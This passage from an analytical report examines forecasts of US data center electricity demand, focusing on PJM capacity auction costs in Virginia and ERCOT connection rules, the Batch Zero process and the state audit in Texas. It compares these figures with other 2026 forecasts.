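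The annual total doesn't show whether power is available at the hours when it is needed. Data centers run all night, and most grid batteries can supply their full output for only a few hours. New clean power also has to meet demand from other customers and replace old plants that close. Solar and wind developers are rushing to use federal tax credits before they expire, so the record pace of building in 2026 and 2027 may not last into the 2030s, when BNEF expects data centers to grow fastest.

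Storage may help sooner, because a data center with batteries can draw less from the grid at the busiest hours. Martucci (2026) reports in *BNEF ups US energy storage deployment forecast by 30%* that BNEF raised its forecast by that amount in October, and that hyperscalers went from showing interest in on-site and nearby storage to placing firm orders during the year. ICF also suggests paying customers to use less power at peak times and getting more capacity from existing power lines. These measures add little electricity, but they could let utilities connect more data centers before new lines and plants are finished.

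Power companies are also planning more gas plants for the grid. BNEF expects only 14.3 GW of gas plants to close through 2030, so the net increase would be more than 50 GW. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, found that planned gas capacity is now comparable to planned solar and wind after adjusting for how much electricity each typically produces. Their figures come from plans companies filed with the federal government. Developers canceled only 2.9% of planned fossil capacity in 2025, compared with 4.7% of planned clean capacity. A data center that waits for a grid connection would therefore still get some of its power from gas.

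## Virginia and the PJM grid

Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. BNEF's public regional figures are for grids rather than states, so the closest available figures are for the PJM grid, which includes Virginia. PJM had about 16 GW of data centers at the end of 2025, more than any other US region, Utility Dive reported. That was a third of the national total. BNEF expects data centers to use 34% of PJM's electricity by 2035, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with about 20% nationally.

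A 34% share would take roughly 63 GW of data centers, four times the 2025 capacity. PJM's customers use around 800 TWh a year. If its 16 GW of data centers run at a little over half of capacity, they use about a tenth of that, which leaves 720 TWh for everyone else. If the 720 TWh doesn't change, a 34% share means about 370 TWh a year for data centers, or an average draw of 42 GW. Dividing that by the 67% utilization estimated earlier for the whole country gives the 63 GW. Growth in other demand would raise the figure.

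In December 2025, BNEF's Nathalie Limandibhratha told Semafor that half of the new demand would be in PJM. Half of BNEF's forecast growth was then 33 GW, which would have brought PJM to around 50 GW in 2035. If both estimates are roughly right, most of the 88 GW that BNEF added to its national forecast in July 2026 is outside PJM.

### Why data centers gathered in northern Virginia

The cluster dates from the 1990s, when northern Virginia had MAE-East, one of the first big points where internet networks exchanged traffic, and AOL moved its headquarters to Loudoun County. Telecommunications companies laid fiber-optic cable to serve them and the federal agencies and contractors nearby, and companies built data centers near the cable. Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, offered cheap and reliable power. Virginia also exempted data center equipment from sales tax, which is worth a lot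 to companies that replace their servers every few years.

The cluster then attracted more data centers. Cloud companies run the same service in several buildings so that one can take over if another fails, and the buildings have to be close together to exchange data without a noticeable delay. Businesses that rely on those services often rent space nearby.

Land and power lines are now scarce there. In 2022, Dominion told developers in eastern Loudoun County that it couldn't fully supply new sites until it had built more transmission lines, so new projects are moving to central and southern Virginia.

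Data center demand is growing faster in other PJM states, from a smaller base. S&P Global's 451 Research expects data centers' grid demand in 2026 to rise by more than half in Ohio, to 5.3 GW, and to more than double in Indiana, to 1.6 GW (S&P Global, *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets*, 2026). Virginia still has the most planned data center construction in PJM by value, followed by Ohio, Pennsylvania and Illinois, according to Industrial Info Resources.

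A developer who chooses Ohio over Loudoun County avoids the crowded local power lines, but both sites depend on the same PJM power plants. Limandibhratha told Semafor that developers showed little sign of leaving the regions where they were already concentrated.

### Data centers' share of Virginia's electricity

Data centers use around 25% of Virginia's electricity, and the research institute EPRI estimated in February 2026 that they could use 39% to 57% by 2030, according to the American Public Power Association. The share would be 39% if developers finish most of the projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, and 57% if they finish all of both, plus 30% of the projects in early planning. A chart in a presentation by EPRI's Scott (2026), *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI*, ranks Virginia first among the states. Even the low estimate for Virginia in 2030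 is nearly twice the share BNEF expects for the country in 2035.

451 Research forecasts that data centers in Virginia will need 16.6 GW of grid power in 2026, up 27.7% from the year before. This is more than BNEF's 16 GW for the whole of PJM, which is impossible if both firms are measuring the same thing in the same year. There are several differences:

- The 16.6 GW is for 2026, while BNEF's figure is for the end of 2025. The growth rate implies about 13 GW for Virginia in 2025.
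- 451 Research includes cryptocurrency mines, as well as the power for cooling and lighting. BNEF may count only computing equipment.
- 451 Research's national total for 2025 is 64.4 GW, 37% higher than BNEF's 47 GW.

Scaling Virginia's 13 GW down by the same proportion as the national totals gives about 9.5 GW. That would be about 60% of PJM's data center capacity at the end of 2025, which is believable.

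Dominion's own list is far longer. The utility told investors that it had about 47 GW of data center capacity in various stages of contracting at the end of September 2025, the same amount that BNEF counted in operation across the United States three months later. The contracts range from agreements to pay for early engineering work to full commitments to buy electricity, so the total measures interest and is not a forecast.

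### Why PJM is short of power plants

In December 2025, BloombergNEF warned that PJM could have 31 GW of data centers by 2030, slightly more than the 28.7 GW of new generation that EIA expected over the same period. But the 31 GW includes the 16 GW that PJM already had at the end of 2025, so data centers would add only about 15 GW, roughly half of the expected new generation.

Some of the new generation only replaces plants that close, and some of it is solar, which contributes little on a winter evening. BNEF has also raised its national forecast for 2030 by 52% since then. If its PJM figure rose in proportion, PJM would have 47 GW of data centers in 2030, and the growth of 31 GW would exceed the new generation.

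PJM also forecasts similarly steep growth. In January 2025, it projected that summer peak demand would rise by about 70 GW over 15 years, to 220 GW, according to PJM's *Planning*. The record is 165 GW, set in 2006. By August 2026, PJM expected that data centers alone could add 70 GW by 2038, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026).

New power plants have been slow to come online, partly because of PJM's procedures. A plant needs PJM's approval to connect to the grid, and by 2022 PJM had received far more applications than it could study, many of them for projects that developers would never build. It stopped reviewing new applications while it worked through the backlog and resumed in 2026, now studying projects in batches. PJM (2026) is also working with Google's Tapestry project to shorten the studies using AI. Plants that applied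 in 2026 still need permits, equipment and several years of construction, so few of them will supply power before 2030.

The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission hired the consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics to study the likely consequences. In the worst case, PJM would have to cut power to some customers on more than 13 days a year, according to DiGangi (2026), *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*. That is more than 100 times as often as PJM's planning standard of one such event in ten years. The scenario assumes high data center growth and little response from anyone, and PJM would probably restrict new connections long before then.

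### How the capacity auction turns forecasts into costs

PJM pays power plants for the electricity they produce, and it also pays them for promising to be available. It sets the price of that promise in a capacity auction, normally held three years ahead:

1. PJM forecasts the highest demand in the future year. Utilities tell it which data centers they expect to serve, and PJM decides how much of that demand to include.
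2. It adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. The result is the amount of capacity it wants to buy.
3. Plant owners offer their capacity at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers and works upward, paying more when supply is scarce, up to a cap. Every accepted plant gets the same price.
4. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay for their share, and pass the cost on to their customers once the future year begins.

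Including a planned data center in the demand forecast can therefore raise the price of capacity from existing power plants, and customers still pay for that capacity if the data center never opens.

PJM held its latest auction in July 2026, for the year starting in June 2028. It bought 138,318 megawatts at $325 per megawatt per day, which comes to $16.4 billion for the year. At the price for the year starting in June 2024, the same capacity would have cost about $1.5 billion.

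The prices below come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). PJM's estimates of prices without the cap come from OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*, and the figures for new capacity come from Power Magazine.

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt-day | Estimated price without cap | New capacity bought |
|---|---|---|---|
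| 2024 | $28.92 | no cap | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | no cap | – |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 2,668 MW |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 774 MW |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 525 MW |

High prices are supposed to encourage companies to build power plants, but the amount of new capacity has fallen in each of the last two auctions. The State of New Jersey blames uncertainty about how much data center demand will appear and how PJM will change its rules. A power plant lasts for decades, but PJM sets prices only one year at a time, so investors can't rely on them. The price cap also limits the reward for building, but PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over its first two auctions, Utility Dive reported.

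Demand has grown much faster than supply. For the auction held in December 2025, PJM raised its forecast of peak demand by 5,250 megawatts, and PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 of that to data centers. PJM raised the forecast by another 2,000 megawatts for the latest auction. That auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's target, compared with about 6,500 in the previous one. PJM still expects a reserve margin of 14.7%, which is smaller than it wants but doesn't make blackouts certain in 2028.

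### How much of the shortage is real

PJM plans a one-time "backstop" purchase to fill the gap, with contracts of up to 15 years for new supply. According to PJM (2026), it wants to start in March 2027 and would pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day. But the projected gap may have nearly disappeared, because utilities have since lowered their forecasts of demand from data centers and other large customers. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may need to buy as little as 630 megawatts, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026).

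The drop in the forecast shortfall from about 6,800 megawatts to 630 within months shows how unreliable the forecasts are. But it may not mean that customers overpaid in July. A 630-megawatt shortfall would still have left supply below PJM's target, and the price might well have reached the cap.

PJM is trying to improve its next forecast, due in January 2027. Utilities must now report whether a data center has signed a contract and ask its developer about any duplicate requests made elsewhere. For the earliest years of the forecast, PJM looks for firm commitments, such as a contract for electric service. It has also hired the consulting firm Charles River Associates to assess demand independently, according to PJM (2026).

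PJM will hold its next capacity auction on 9 December 2026, a month before that forecast. Consumer advocates from Maryland and four other states have asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees PJM, to postpone the auction, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). They warn that customers could pay billions of dollars for speculative data centers. The market monitor also wants a delay, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026). PJM argues that a delay would be disruptive and that the price cap already protects customers.

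### What the market monitor attributes to data centers

Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, attributed $6.3 billion (38%) of the $16.4 billion in the latest auction to data centers. Over the last four auctions, he attributed $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total (46%) to them, Utility Dive reported. Carrier Management (2026) reported that data centers had raised costs by "more than 60%", which is the same $6.3 billion as a percentage of the $10.1 billion the latest auction would have cost without them (62%).

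The $6.3 billion is about $94 a year for each of the 67 million people PJM serves. But businesses pay part of it, and the auction total overstates what customers pay because some utilities own power plants or have bought capacity under separate contracts.

The monitor's 38% figure estimates how much lower the total would be without data centers. It is higher than their share of PJM's electricity use, which is only about a tenth, because their demand raises the price that everyone pays. This is a reasonable way to measure their effect, but data centers aren't the only cause. The same data centers would have raised the price by less if PJM had approved new plants faster or if owners had closed fewer old ones.

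The published figure also understates data centers' effect because the auction price was capped. At the uncapped price of $554.72, the capacity PJM bought would have cost about $28 billion. If the auction would still have cost $10.1 billion without data centers, their effect would have been about $18 billion, nearly three times the published figure.

The wholesale cost of electricity includes energy and transmission as well as capacity. Wholesale costs in PJM rose 46% in the first part of 2026, to $56.7 billion, and the monitor attributed 9% of the total to data centers, according to Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026). That share is about $5 billion, less than a third of the $18 billion increase. Tom's Hardware had reported in July that the monitor attributed a 75.5% increase in regional power costs directly to data centers, a claim that is hard to reconcile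 with these figures.

Most customers have already seen the big increase in capacity charges. The 2028 price is close to the 2027 price, so their bills should change little when it takes effect. The increase since 2024 is large, especially for industry. An executive at the energy company Unison Energy estimated in Utility Dive that the monthly capacity charge for a factory that draws 10 megawatts will probably go from around $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028.

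Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own power plants. PJM would hold a separate auction for those that can't, so that other customers wouldn't pay for capacity that data centers might never use.

### The evidence that data centers lower bills

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, finding that data centers modestly lowered average US retail electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Two of the three work for EPRI.

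Their explanation is that much of a utility's cost is fixed. In a hypothetical example, a utility spends $1 billion a year on power lines and sells 20 TWh, so the lines cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center buys another 5 TWh and the lines can handle it, that cost falls to 4 cents for everyone. New power plants can also be cheaper than the average existing plant. Prices rise instead if the utility has to build expensive new equipment, or if the data center doesn't pay enough for the costs it adds.

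Comparing states directly would be misleading, because developers may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap. The researchers therefore looked for something that attracts data centers but doesn't otherwise affect electricity prices, and chose the length of the interstate highways planned in each state in 1947. Data centers need fiber, which companies often lay along highways. After adjusting for population and economic output, the researchers estimated that 10% more data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 0.4%.

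The result is uncertain, with a plausible range from about a third of that effect to more than three times it. An alternative test based on year-to-year changes found no effect. Watten and colleagues suggest that the benefit takes time to appear. They also estimate that data centers lowered the average household's rates by 6% from 2019 to 2024, but this applies their estimate for the whole decade to those five years. Their separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 would give about 3%.

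The study and the monitor's figures are compatible because they cover different periods. The capacity price stayed at $28.92 until the end of May 2025, five months after the study's data end. The researchers warn that shortages of turbines and transformers, the kind of shortage PJM has, could reverse the effect. In a shorter brief, Watten and colleagues add that their results may not apply to today's much larger AI data centers.

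The study also compares states, but the latest capacity price was the same across all of PJM. A data center in Virginia can therefore raise bills in New Jersey as much as in Virginia, and a comparison between states would largely miss that. The study tested for effects on neighboring states and found nothing statistically significant, but its highway measure worked poorly for that test.

Virginia's experience fits the study. Data centers used more than 20% of the state's electricity in 2024, yet its residential prices rose by about the national average from 2015 to 2024. This is good evidence that a state can add many data centers without unusual price increases while it has spare capacity, but it doesn't help much in predicting what will happen now that PJM is short of capacity.

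### Virginia's response

Virginia has mostly tried to control who pays. In November 2025, its utility regulator, the State Corporation Commission, approved a new rate class, starting in January 2027, for Dominion customers that need at least 25 megawatts. They must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they request, and 60% of the generation capacity, whether they use it or not. A data center that requests 100 megawatts and uses only 40 would still pay for 85 megawatts of transmission and distribution capacity and 60 megawatts of generation.

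These minimum payments address the main risk in the fixed-cost argument, which is that a utility builds for data centers that never arrive and other customers have to pay. They also discourage developers from requesting more power than they need, which should make Dominion's forecasts more accurate. They offer less protection against high capacity prices, because a data center that pays its full bill can still raise the price for everyone else.

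The state has done less about where the power comes from. In July 2026, it failed to require data centers to use clean energy. A 2020 law requires Dominion to supply only carbon-free electricity by 2045, with exceptions for reliability. Rapid growth in demand makes that target harder to meet and gives the utility a reason to build more gas plants.

Virginia can't fix PJM's market alone, and in April 2026 Governor Abigail Spanberger joined other governors from both parties in urging PJM to help protect households from data center costs, S&P Global reported. The transmission system is also under strain. Congestion costs, which arise when full power lines force PJM to use more expensive plants, rose 64% in 2024, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

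PJM proposes to divide the cost of the backstop purchase among its zones according to how much demand from large customers grows in each, so Dominion's zone could bear a large share. PJM would charge the companies that supply electricity, not the data centers themselves. Virginia regulators would then have to decide how much of the cost those companies can pass on to households.

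## Texas and the ERCOT grid

BNEF's forecast for 2025 was further off in Texas than in any other region. BNEF had expected 7.4 GW of data centers on the ERCOT grid by the end of the year, but the total reached 8.9 GW, Utility Dive reported. The error was 20%, compared with 16% for the whole country.

BNEF has since raised its outlook for Texas. In December 2025, it expected the state to have 14 GW of data centers in 2035, according to Axios. By August 2026, it expected data centers in ERCOT to pass 17 GW as early as 2030, Utility Dive reported. A forecast attributed to BNEF says data centers will use 22% of ERCOT's electricity in 2035, but BNEF's public summary doesn't include that figure.

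Data centers would need roughly 22 to 29 GW of capacity to reach 22% of ERCOT's electricity use. ERCOT's customers use around 490 TWh a year, of which data centers probably use about 40 TWh. If the other 450 TWh doesn't change, a 22% share would be 127 TWh, which would require 22 GW at the 67% utilization estimated earlier for the country. If other demand grows by a third, data centers would need 29 GW. On these numbers, Texas accounts for only about 8 to 15 GW of the 88 GW that BNEF added to its national forecast.

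BNEF expects data center capacity to grow more slowly in Texas than in the country as a whole. Capacity in ERCOT would not quite double between 2025 and 2030, while national capacity would grow to two and a half times its 2025 level. BNEF tracks about 50 GW of projects in Texas, or 20% of the US pipeline, which puts the whole pipeline at about 250 GW. It expects 8.25 GW to open in ERCOT by 2030, equal to 17% of the Texas pipeline, compared with 28% for the country.

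This is likely because more than 70% of the Texas projects are at an early stage. BNEF said it could revise its 2030 forecast for ERCOT "significantly higher" if the state's new connection process goes as planned.

### Why other counts for Texas differ

451 Research expects data centers in Texas to need 13.5 GW of grid power in 2026, S&P Global reported, almost as much as BNEF had forecast for 2035. The growth rate of 35.9% implies 9.9 GW in 2025, only about 1 GW away from BNEF's estimate for that year.

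451 Research counts cryptocurrency mines and covers the whole state, including El Paso, most of the Panhandle and parts of East Texas, which are on other grids. Fermi America's planned 11 GW campus in Amarillo, for example, is outside ERCOT's territory. However, 451 Research leaves out power that data centers generate themselves.

Cooling may not explain any of the gap, because a BNEF chart of data center demand by grid region, in EESI's *Sustainable Energy in America Factbook* (2026), defines power demand as the electricity used by the entire facility. It is still odd that the two firms' figures are closer in Texas, which has many cryptocurrency mines, than in the country as a whole, where 451 Research's total is 37% higher.

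ERCOT's count is lower. In April 2026, it had observed 5.9 GW of large loads in operation and had approved another 3.2 GW that hadn't started, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. A "large load" is a customer that needs at least 75 MW, so the count includes big factories but leaves out smaller data centers. The 5.9 GW figure also appears to measure the power sites have drawn, not the most they could draw.

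### Why developers choose Texas

Land in Texas is cheap, and counties have little power to block development. The Texas Tribune found that more than half of the state's planned data centers are in unincorporated areas, where the county is the only local government. The state also offers tax exemptions, worth more than a billion dollars to a group of the largest data centers, according to ABC13's *ERCOT predicts energy use could quadruple in the next 6 years*.

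West Texas often produces more natural gas than its pipelines can carry, so developers there can get fuel cheaply. They can also convert cryptocurrency mines that already have a power supply. The mining company Core Scientific, which is expanding into AI, has 300 megawatts at its site in Pecos, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites*.

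New power plants have also come online much faster than in PJM. About 23 GW of generation joined the ERCOT grid between 2024 and 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. ERCOT lets a new plant connect before the surrounding lines can carry all its output, and reduces that output when the lines are full. Because the grid lies inside one state and has few links to other states, Texas can change most of the grid's rules without federal approval.

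### How ERCOT pays for power plants

ERCOT runs an "energy-only" market, in which power plants earn money by selling electricity or providing short-term reserves. It has no capacity auction, so plant owners aren't paid for committing to have their plants available in three years.

Wholesale prices in Texas are usually a few tens of dollars per megawatt-hour, but they can rise to $5,000 when supply is short. Plants that seldom run have to recover much of their cost in those rare hours. PJM's latest auction pays plant owners about $119,000 a year for each megawatt. A Texas plant that spends $50 on fuel per megawatt-hour would need about 24 hours a year at $5,000 to earn as much after fuel.

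Texas customers don't pay in advance for power plants to serve data centers that may never open, because investors take that risk. Customers can still end up paying for power lines that nobody needs. They also have no guarantee of reserve capacity, because supply depends on what investors choose to build. If investors doubt the forecasts and the data centers arrive anyway, high prices will attract new plants, but only after a delay of several years, while a data center can be finished in two.

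The state has changed the market to reduce this risk. In 2023 it created the Texas Energy Fund, which offers cheap loans for new gas plants. The gas capacity waiting to connect to the grid had grown by 271% by early 2026, according to *ERCOT Update*, a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas (2026). But developers had already withdrawn about 35% of the gas projects proposed for the fund, partly because of turbine shortages, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*.

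In July 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a new reserve service. According to ERCOT (2026), it will pay plants that can run on demand to be available during hours when demand is higher or wind and solar output is lower than forecast. Some power companies wanted the service to support a broader reliability standard. As approved, it helps cover short-term power shortages but does less to ensure that the state has enough power plants in 2030.

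### Whether solar and storage can prevent a shortage

In December 2025, BNEF warned that data centers could start to strain the Texas grid as soon as 2028, Axios reported, even though it expected solar capacity to triple over the next decade and storage to grow from 10 GW to 40 GW by 2035. BNEF has since raised its data center forecast, so the risk has probably grown unless new supply has grown too.

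The official reserve margin would be a useful check, but ERCOT hasn't updated it. ERCOT skipped its May 2026 report on capacity, demand and reserves, with the regulator's permission, because its demand forecast wasn't ready. ERCOT (2026) says the December report could also be late.

The ERCOT grid did well in the summer of 2026. An analyst quoted by Utility Dive said it had gone without emergencies as of mid-August and credited solar power. Demand reached a record 91.1 GW at 6 p.m. on 22 July, and natural gas supplied 48% of the power and solar 32% (EIA, 2026). Mey (2026) reported that demand averaged 74.5 GW over a week in late August, 10% more than in any week of the previous summer.

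Meeting demand is harder after sunset. ERCOT had put the chance of an emergency in July at less than 1%, with the risk between 8 and 9 p.m. The battery projects in ERCOT's connection queue total 171 GW and could store about 410 gigawatt-hours, according to Vegas, enough to run at full power for about 2.4 hours on average.

At that ratio, the 40 GW of storage that BNEF expects in 2035 would hold 96 gigawatt-hours. Data centers with 17 GW of capacity and 60% utilization would drain it in a little over nine hours, even if the batteries served nobody else. The batteries could cover a summer evening but not several cold, cloudy winter days, when the state would depend on gas plants and its authority to disconnect large customers.

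### ERCOT's forecast of 368 gigawatts

In April 2026, ERCOT published a preliminary forecast that peak demand would reach 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, more than four times the record at the time. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?*, data centers make up over 235 GW of the 2032 figure. That is more data center demand than BNEF expects for the entire country in 2035.

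ERCOT immediately said its forecast was too high. It called the forecast a snapshot for planning and "not a prediction of what will be built." According to Utility Dive, state law required ERCOT to include what utilities reported about large customers. Those reports cover signed contracts and also projects that a utility officer has vouched for in a letter, according to the Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026). The forecast for 2026 was 112 GW, about 21 GW above July's record.

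The queue of large customers asking to connect to the ERCOT grid grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025 and 474 GW in June 2026. Some of these requests are duplicates, and many are at a very early stage. In April 2026, the applicants for 321 GW of the 446 GW then in the queue had not submitted any studies to ERCOT, Data Center Frontier reported.

The table compares these totals with BNEF's figures. The numbers don't all cover the same customers or years, but the gap is too large to be explained by those differences.

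| Measure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All large customers in the queue, about 90% data centers | 474 GW | Vegas |
| Data centers in the preliminary forecast for 2032 | over 235 GW | FOX 7 Austin |
| Large customers eligible for ERCOT's first group study | 205 GW | Vegas |
| Contracts held by one utility, AEP Texas, through 2030 | 41 GW | Data Center Frontier |
| BNEF's forecast for ERCOT data centers in 2030 | 17 GW | Utility Dive |
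| ERCOT data centers at the end of 2025 | 8.9 GW | Utility Dive |

The AEP Texas contracts are the strongest evidence against BNEF's forecast. Data centers and cryptocurrency mines account for 88% of the contracted power, or 36 GW, which is twice what BNEF forecasts for all of ERCOT. But the utility says the timing depends on available resources, and a customer may take years to use all the power in its contract.

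In its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), ERCOT offered the regulator two ways to correct the forecast. One was to count only the most advanced projects in its new group study, known as Batch Zero. The other was to check how many of the data centers and other computing sites due to open by March 2026 had opened, and scale down future projects in the same proportion. ERCOT had used historical data to adjust an earlier forecast, which added about 60 GW by 2031, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025).

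In June, the regulator chose the second method. It excludes speculative projects more reliably than a utility officer's letter does, but it may not bring the forecast close to BNEF's. By late July, projects totaling 65 GW had qualified for the most advanced category, and another 25 GW might qualify. Even 65 GW is almost four times BNEF's forecast for 2030, although that total includes other industries and sites that will take years to reach full power.

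The research firm Enverus's estimate is closer to BNEF's. Enverus estimates that the queue contains about 12 GW of data centers that are very likely to go ahead. Added to the 8.9 GW already operating at the end of 2025, that would bring the total to about 21 GW.

### Senate Bill 6 and the Batch Zero study

Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, set new obligations for customers with loads of 75 megawatts or more, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm. Developers must disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere, which helps ERCOT find duplicates. AEP Texas also asks for proof that a developer controls its site and can pay for the connection.

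The law also lets ERCOT cut power to large customers in an emergency. Lawyers on a podcast described in Mondaq's *The Texas Legal and Regulatory Landscape for Data Center Development* call this a "kill switch." These cuts are the main protection for households if data centers grow faster than power plants. ERCOT was due to start using the first version of its control-room software for them in June 2026.

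A data center that wants to take power directly from an existing plant faces additional rules, because the plant must remain available to the rest of the grid in an emergency. Vegas said these rules apply only to plants that existed before September 2025, so developers can avoid them by building new generation.

Batch Zero is how ERCOT now decides who can connect. Until 2026, utilities studied each large project separately, but every new project changed the flow of power and could invalidate the studies of earlier ones. In Batch Zero, ERCOT studies the eligible projects together. ERCOT (2026) calls it the first such process for large customers at any US grid operator. The original plan had six steps:

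1. By 10 July 2026, most developers needed a qualifying study and a "dynamic model," which simulates how their site would respond to disturbances on the grid.
2. By 24 July, utilities submitted the rest of each application. Most developers also had to post $50,000 per megawatt as security, according to Soos (2026), in *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*. For a 1 GW project, that is $50 million.
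3. ERCOT sorts the projects. "Base load" projects keep the capacity that earlier studies gave them. "Studied load" projects compete for what is left, and the others wait for a later batch.
4. ERCOT simulates the whole grid and tells each developer how much power it can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. A 1 GW studied project might get 300 megawatts in 2028 and the rest in 2031 (invented figures), or nothing until a later batch.
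5. In the second quarter of 2027, developers decide whether to commit money to their projects.
6. In fall 2027, ERCOT publishes the final plan for new power lines. It starts accepting applications for the next batch that summer.

Developers can improve their chances by generating some of their own power, which reduces the grid capacity they need. They can also let ERCOT cut their consumption when local lines are full, in return for earlier grid access.

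The requirements have removed some weak projects, but fewer than outsiders expected. *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026) reports that Enverus predicted in June that 55 projects totaling 21.7 GW would get into Batch Zero. A month later, ERCOT's preliminary count was 326 projects totaling 205 GW. The gap may shrink as ERCOT checks the applications, since only about 18% of the first 290 dynamic models were acceptable on first review.

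### The pause and what it means for BNEF's forecast

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the connection process, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT stopped approving data centers of 75 megawatts or more for connection. It issued conditional classifications for the Batch Zero projects on 3 September, a month late, according to its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). ERCOT plans to file its audit report on 10 December, a week before the regulator meets. An ERCOT executive told regulators that the Batch Zero study would miss its 9 April 2027 deadline, Utility Dive reported.

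BloombergNEF wrote in November 2026 that Batch Zero "has yet to produce evidence of positive impact." No project had received an allocation from it by then, so there could hardly have been any. In the same report, BloombergNEF found that most policies for speeding up connections are too new to evaluate.

A short pause should have little effect on BNEF's national forecast, because BNEF had expected only 1.2 GW of new data centers in ERCOT between the second quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. Smaller sites can also keep connecting. In April, ERCOT knew of 157 planned data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 to 75 MW, totaling almost 8.8 GW.

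If the audit goes smoothly, BNEF's forecast for Texas may be too low. When the pause began, 17 data centers and cryptocurrency mines needed only ERCOT's final approval. Their planned demand reaches 6.6 GW over about five years, or 80% of the growth BNEF expects in ERCOT through 2030. Another 23 large projects, totaling 8.8 GW, were potentially on course to connect in the first half of 2027. Some may be factories, and some will use less power than they requested, but the 40 projects total almost twice the growth BNEF expects.

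### West Texas and on-site gas

BloombergNEF doesn't explain in its public summary why construction may be getting riskier in West Texas. One problem there is that many data centers switch to backup power when the grid's voltage drops for a fraction of a second, as it can after a lightning strike. If several large sites do this at once, the grid suddenly has too much generation, which can destabilize it.

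ERCOT found four groups of large customers, in West Texas and in the north of the state, that could together drop more than 3.2 GW of demand during a grid disturbance. None exceeded the danger threshold in June 2026, but all could if their approved sites reached full power. In July, the regulator approved a rule requiring large computing sites to stay connected through such disturbances. Developers may have to change equipment or wait longer to reach full power.

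Developers can avoid the connection process by generating power on site with gas, and the pause has made this more attractive. Soos, a lawyer, suggested that developers who need power quickly consider options that don't depend on ERCOT. Enverus also expects the audit to push more developers toward on-site generation. BNEF hasn't published a Texas total for planned on-site gas, but Haubert reports that Enverus counts 23 projects in the state, totaling about 12 GW, that are bypassing the queue with their own power. If they all use gas, their capacity would equal about a tenth of the on-site gas capacity that BNEF had counted nationwide by July.

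## How the forecast compares with others published in 2026

BNEF forecasts that data centers will use about 12% of US electricity in 2030, which is near the middle of the national forecasts published in 2026. Its 20% figure for 2035 is harder to compare because most forecasts stop at 2030, but it is slightly above the 2035 high case from Rhodium Group, a research firm.

The forecasts differ in method and coverage. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, worked from lists of data center projects (*Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs*, 2026), while Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab worked from shipments of computing equipment. *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy*, by Carter, King and colleagues at Rhodium (2026), projected growth rates. *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA),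 covers the United States within a worldwide forecast. 451 Research, part of S&P Global, counts the power that grids supply to data centers. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the US government's long-term outlook, reports only the electricity that servers use.

| Forecaster (2026) | Method | What it counts | Recent level | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, February | Equipment shipments | Data centers | about 185 TWh (2024) | about 430 TWh | – |
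| EPRI, February | Projects, by stage | Data centers and cryptocurrency mines | 177–192 TWh, 4–5% (2024) | 380–790 TWh, 9–17% | – |
| Carter and colleagues, April | Growth rates | Share of electricity generated | – | 10%, high case 14% | 12%, high case 18% |
| EIA, April | Stock of servers | Servers only, without cooling | – | – | – (446–818 TWh in 2050) |
| Smith and colleagues, June | Equipment shipments | Data centers without cryptocurrency mines | 192 TWh, 4.7% (2024) | 649 TWh, 11.8% (range 9.5–15.3%) | – |
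| BNEF, July | Projects and historic build rates | Data centers | 5.9% (mid-2026) | about 12% | about 20% |
| 451 Research | Grid power supplied | Data centers and cryptocurrency mines | 64.4 GW (2025) | 728 TWh | – |

### EPRI's project count

EPRI's method is the closest to BNEF's. It sorts unfinished data centers into three stages and makes three assumptions about how many will be running by 2030:

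- In the low case, developers finish most of the projects under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. Data centers then use 9% of US electricity.
- In the medium case, they finish everything under construction, 75% of advanced planning and 10% of early planning, for a share of 13%.
- In the high case, they finish everything in the first two stages and 30% of early planning, for a share of 17%.

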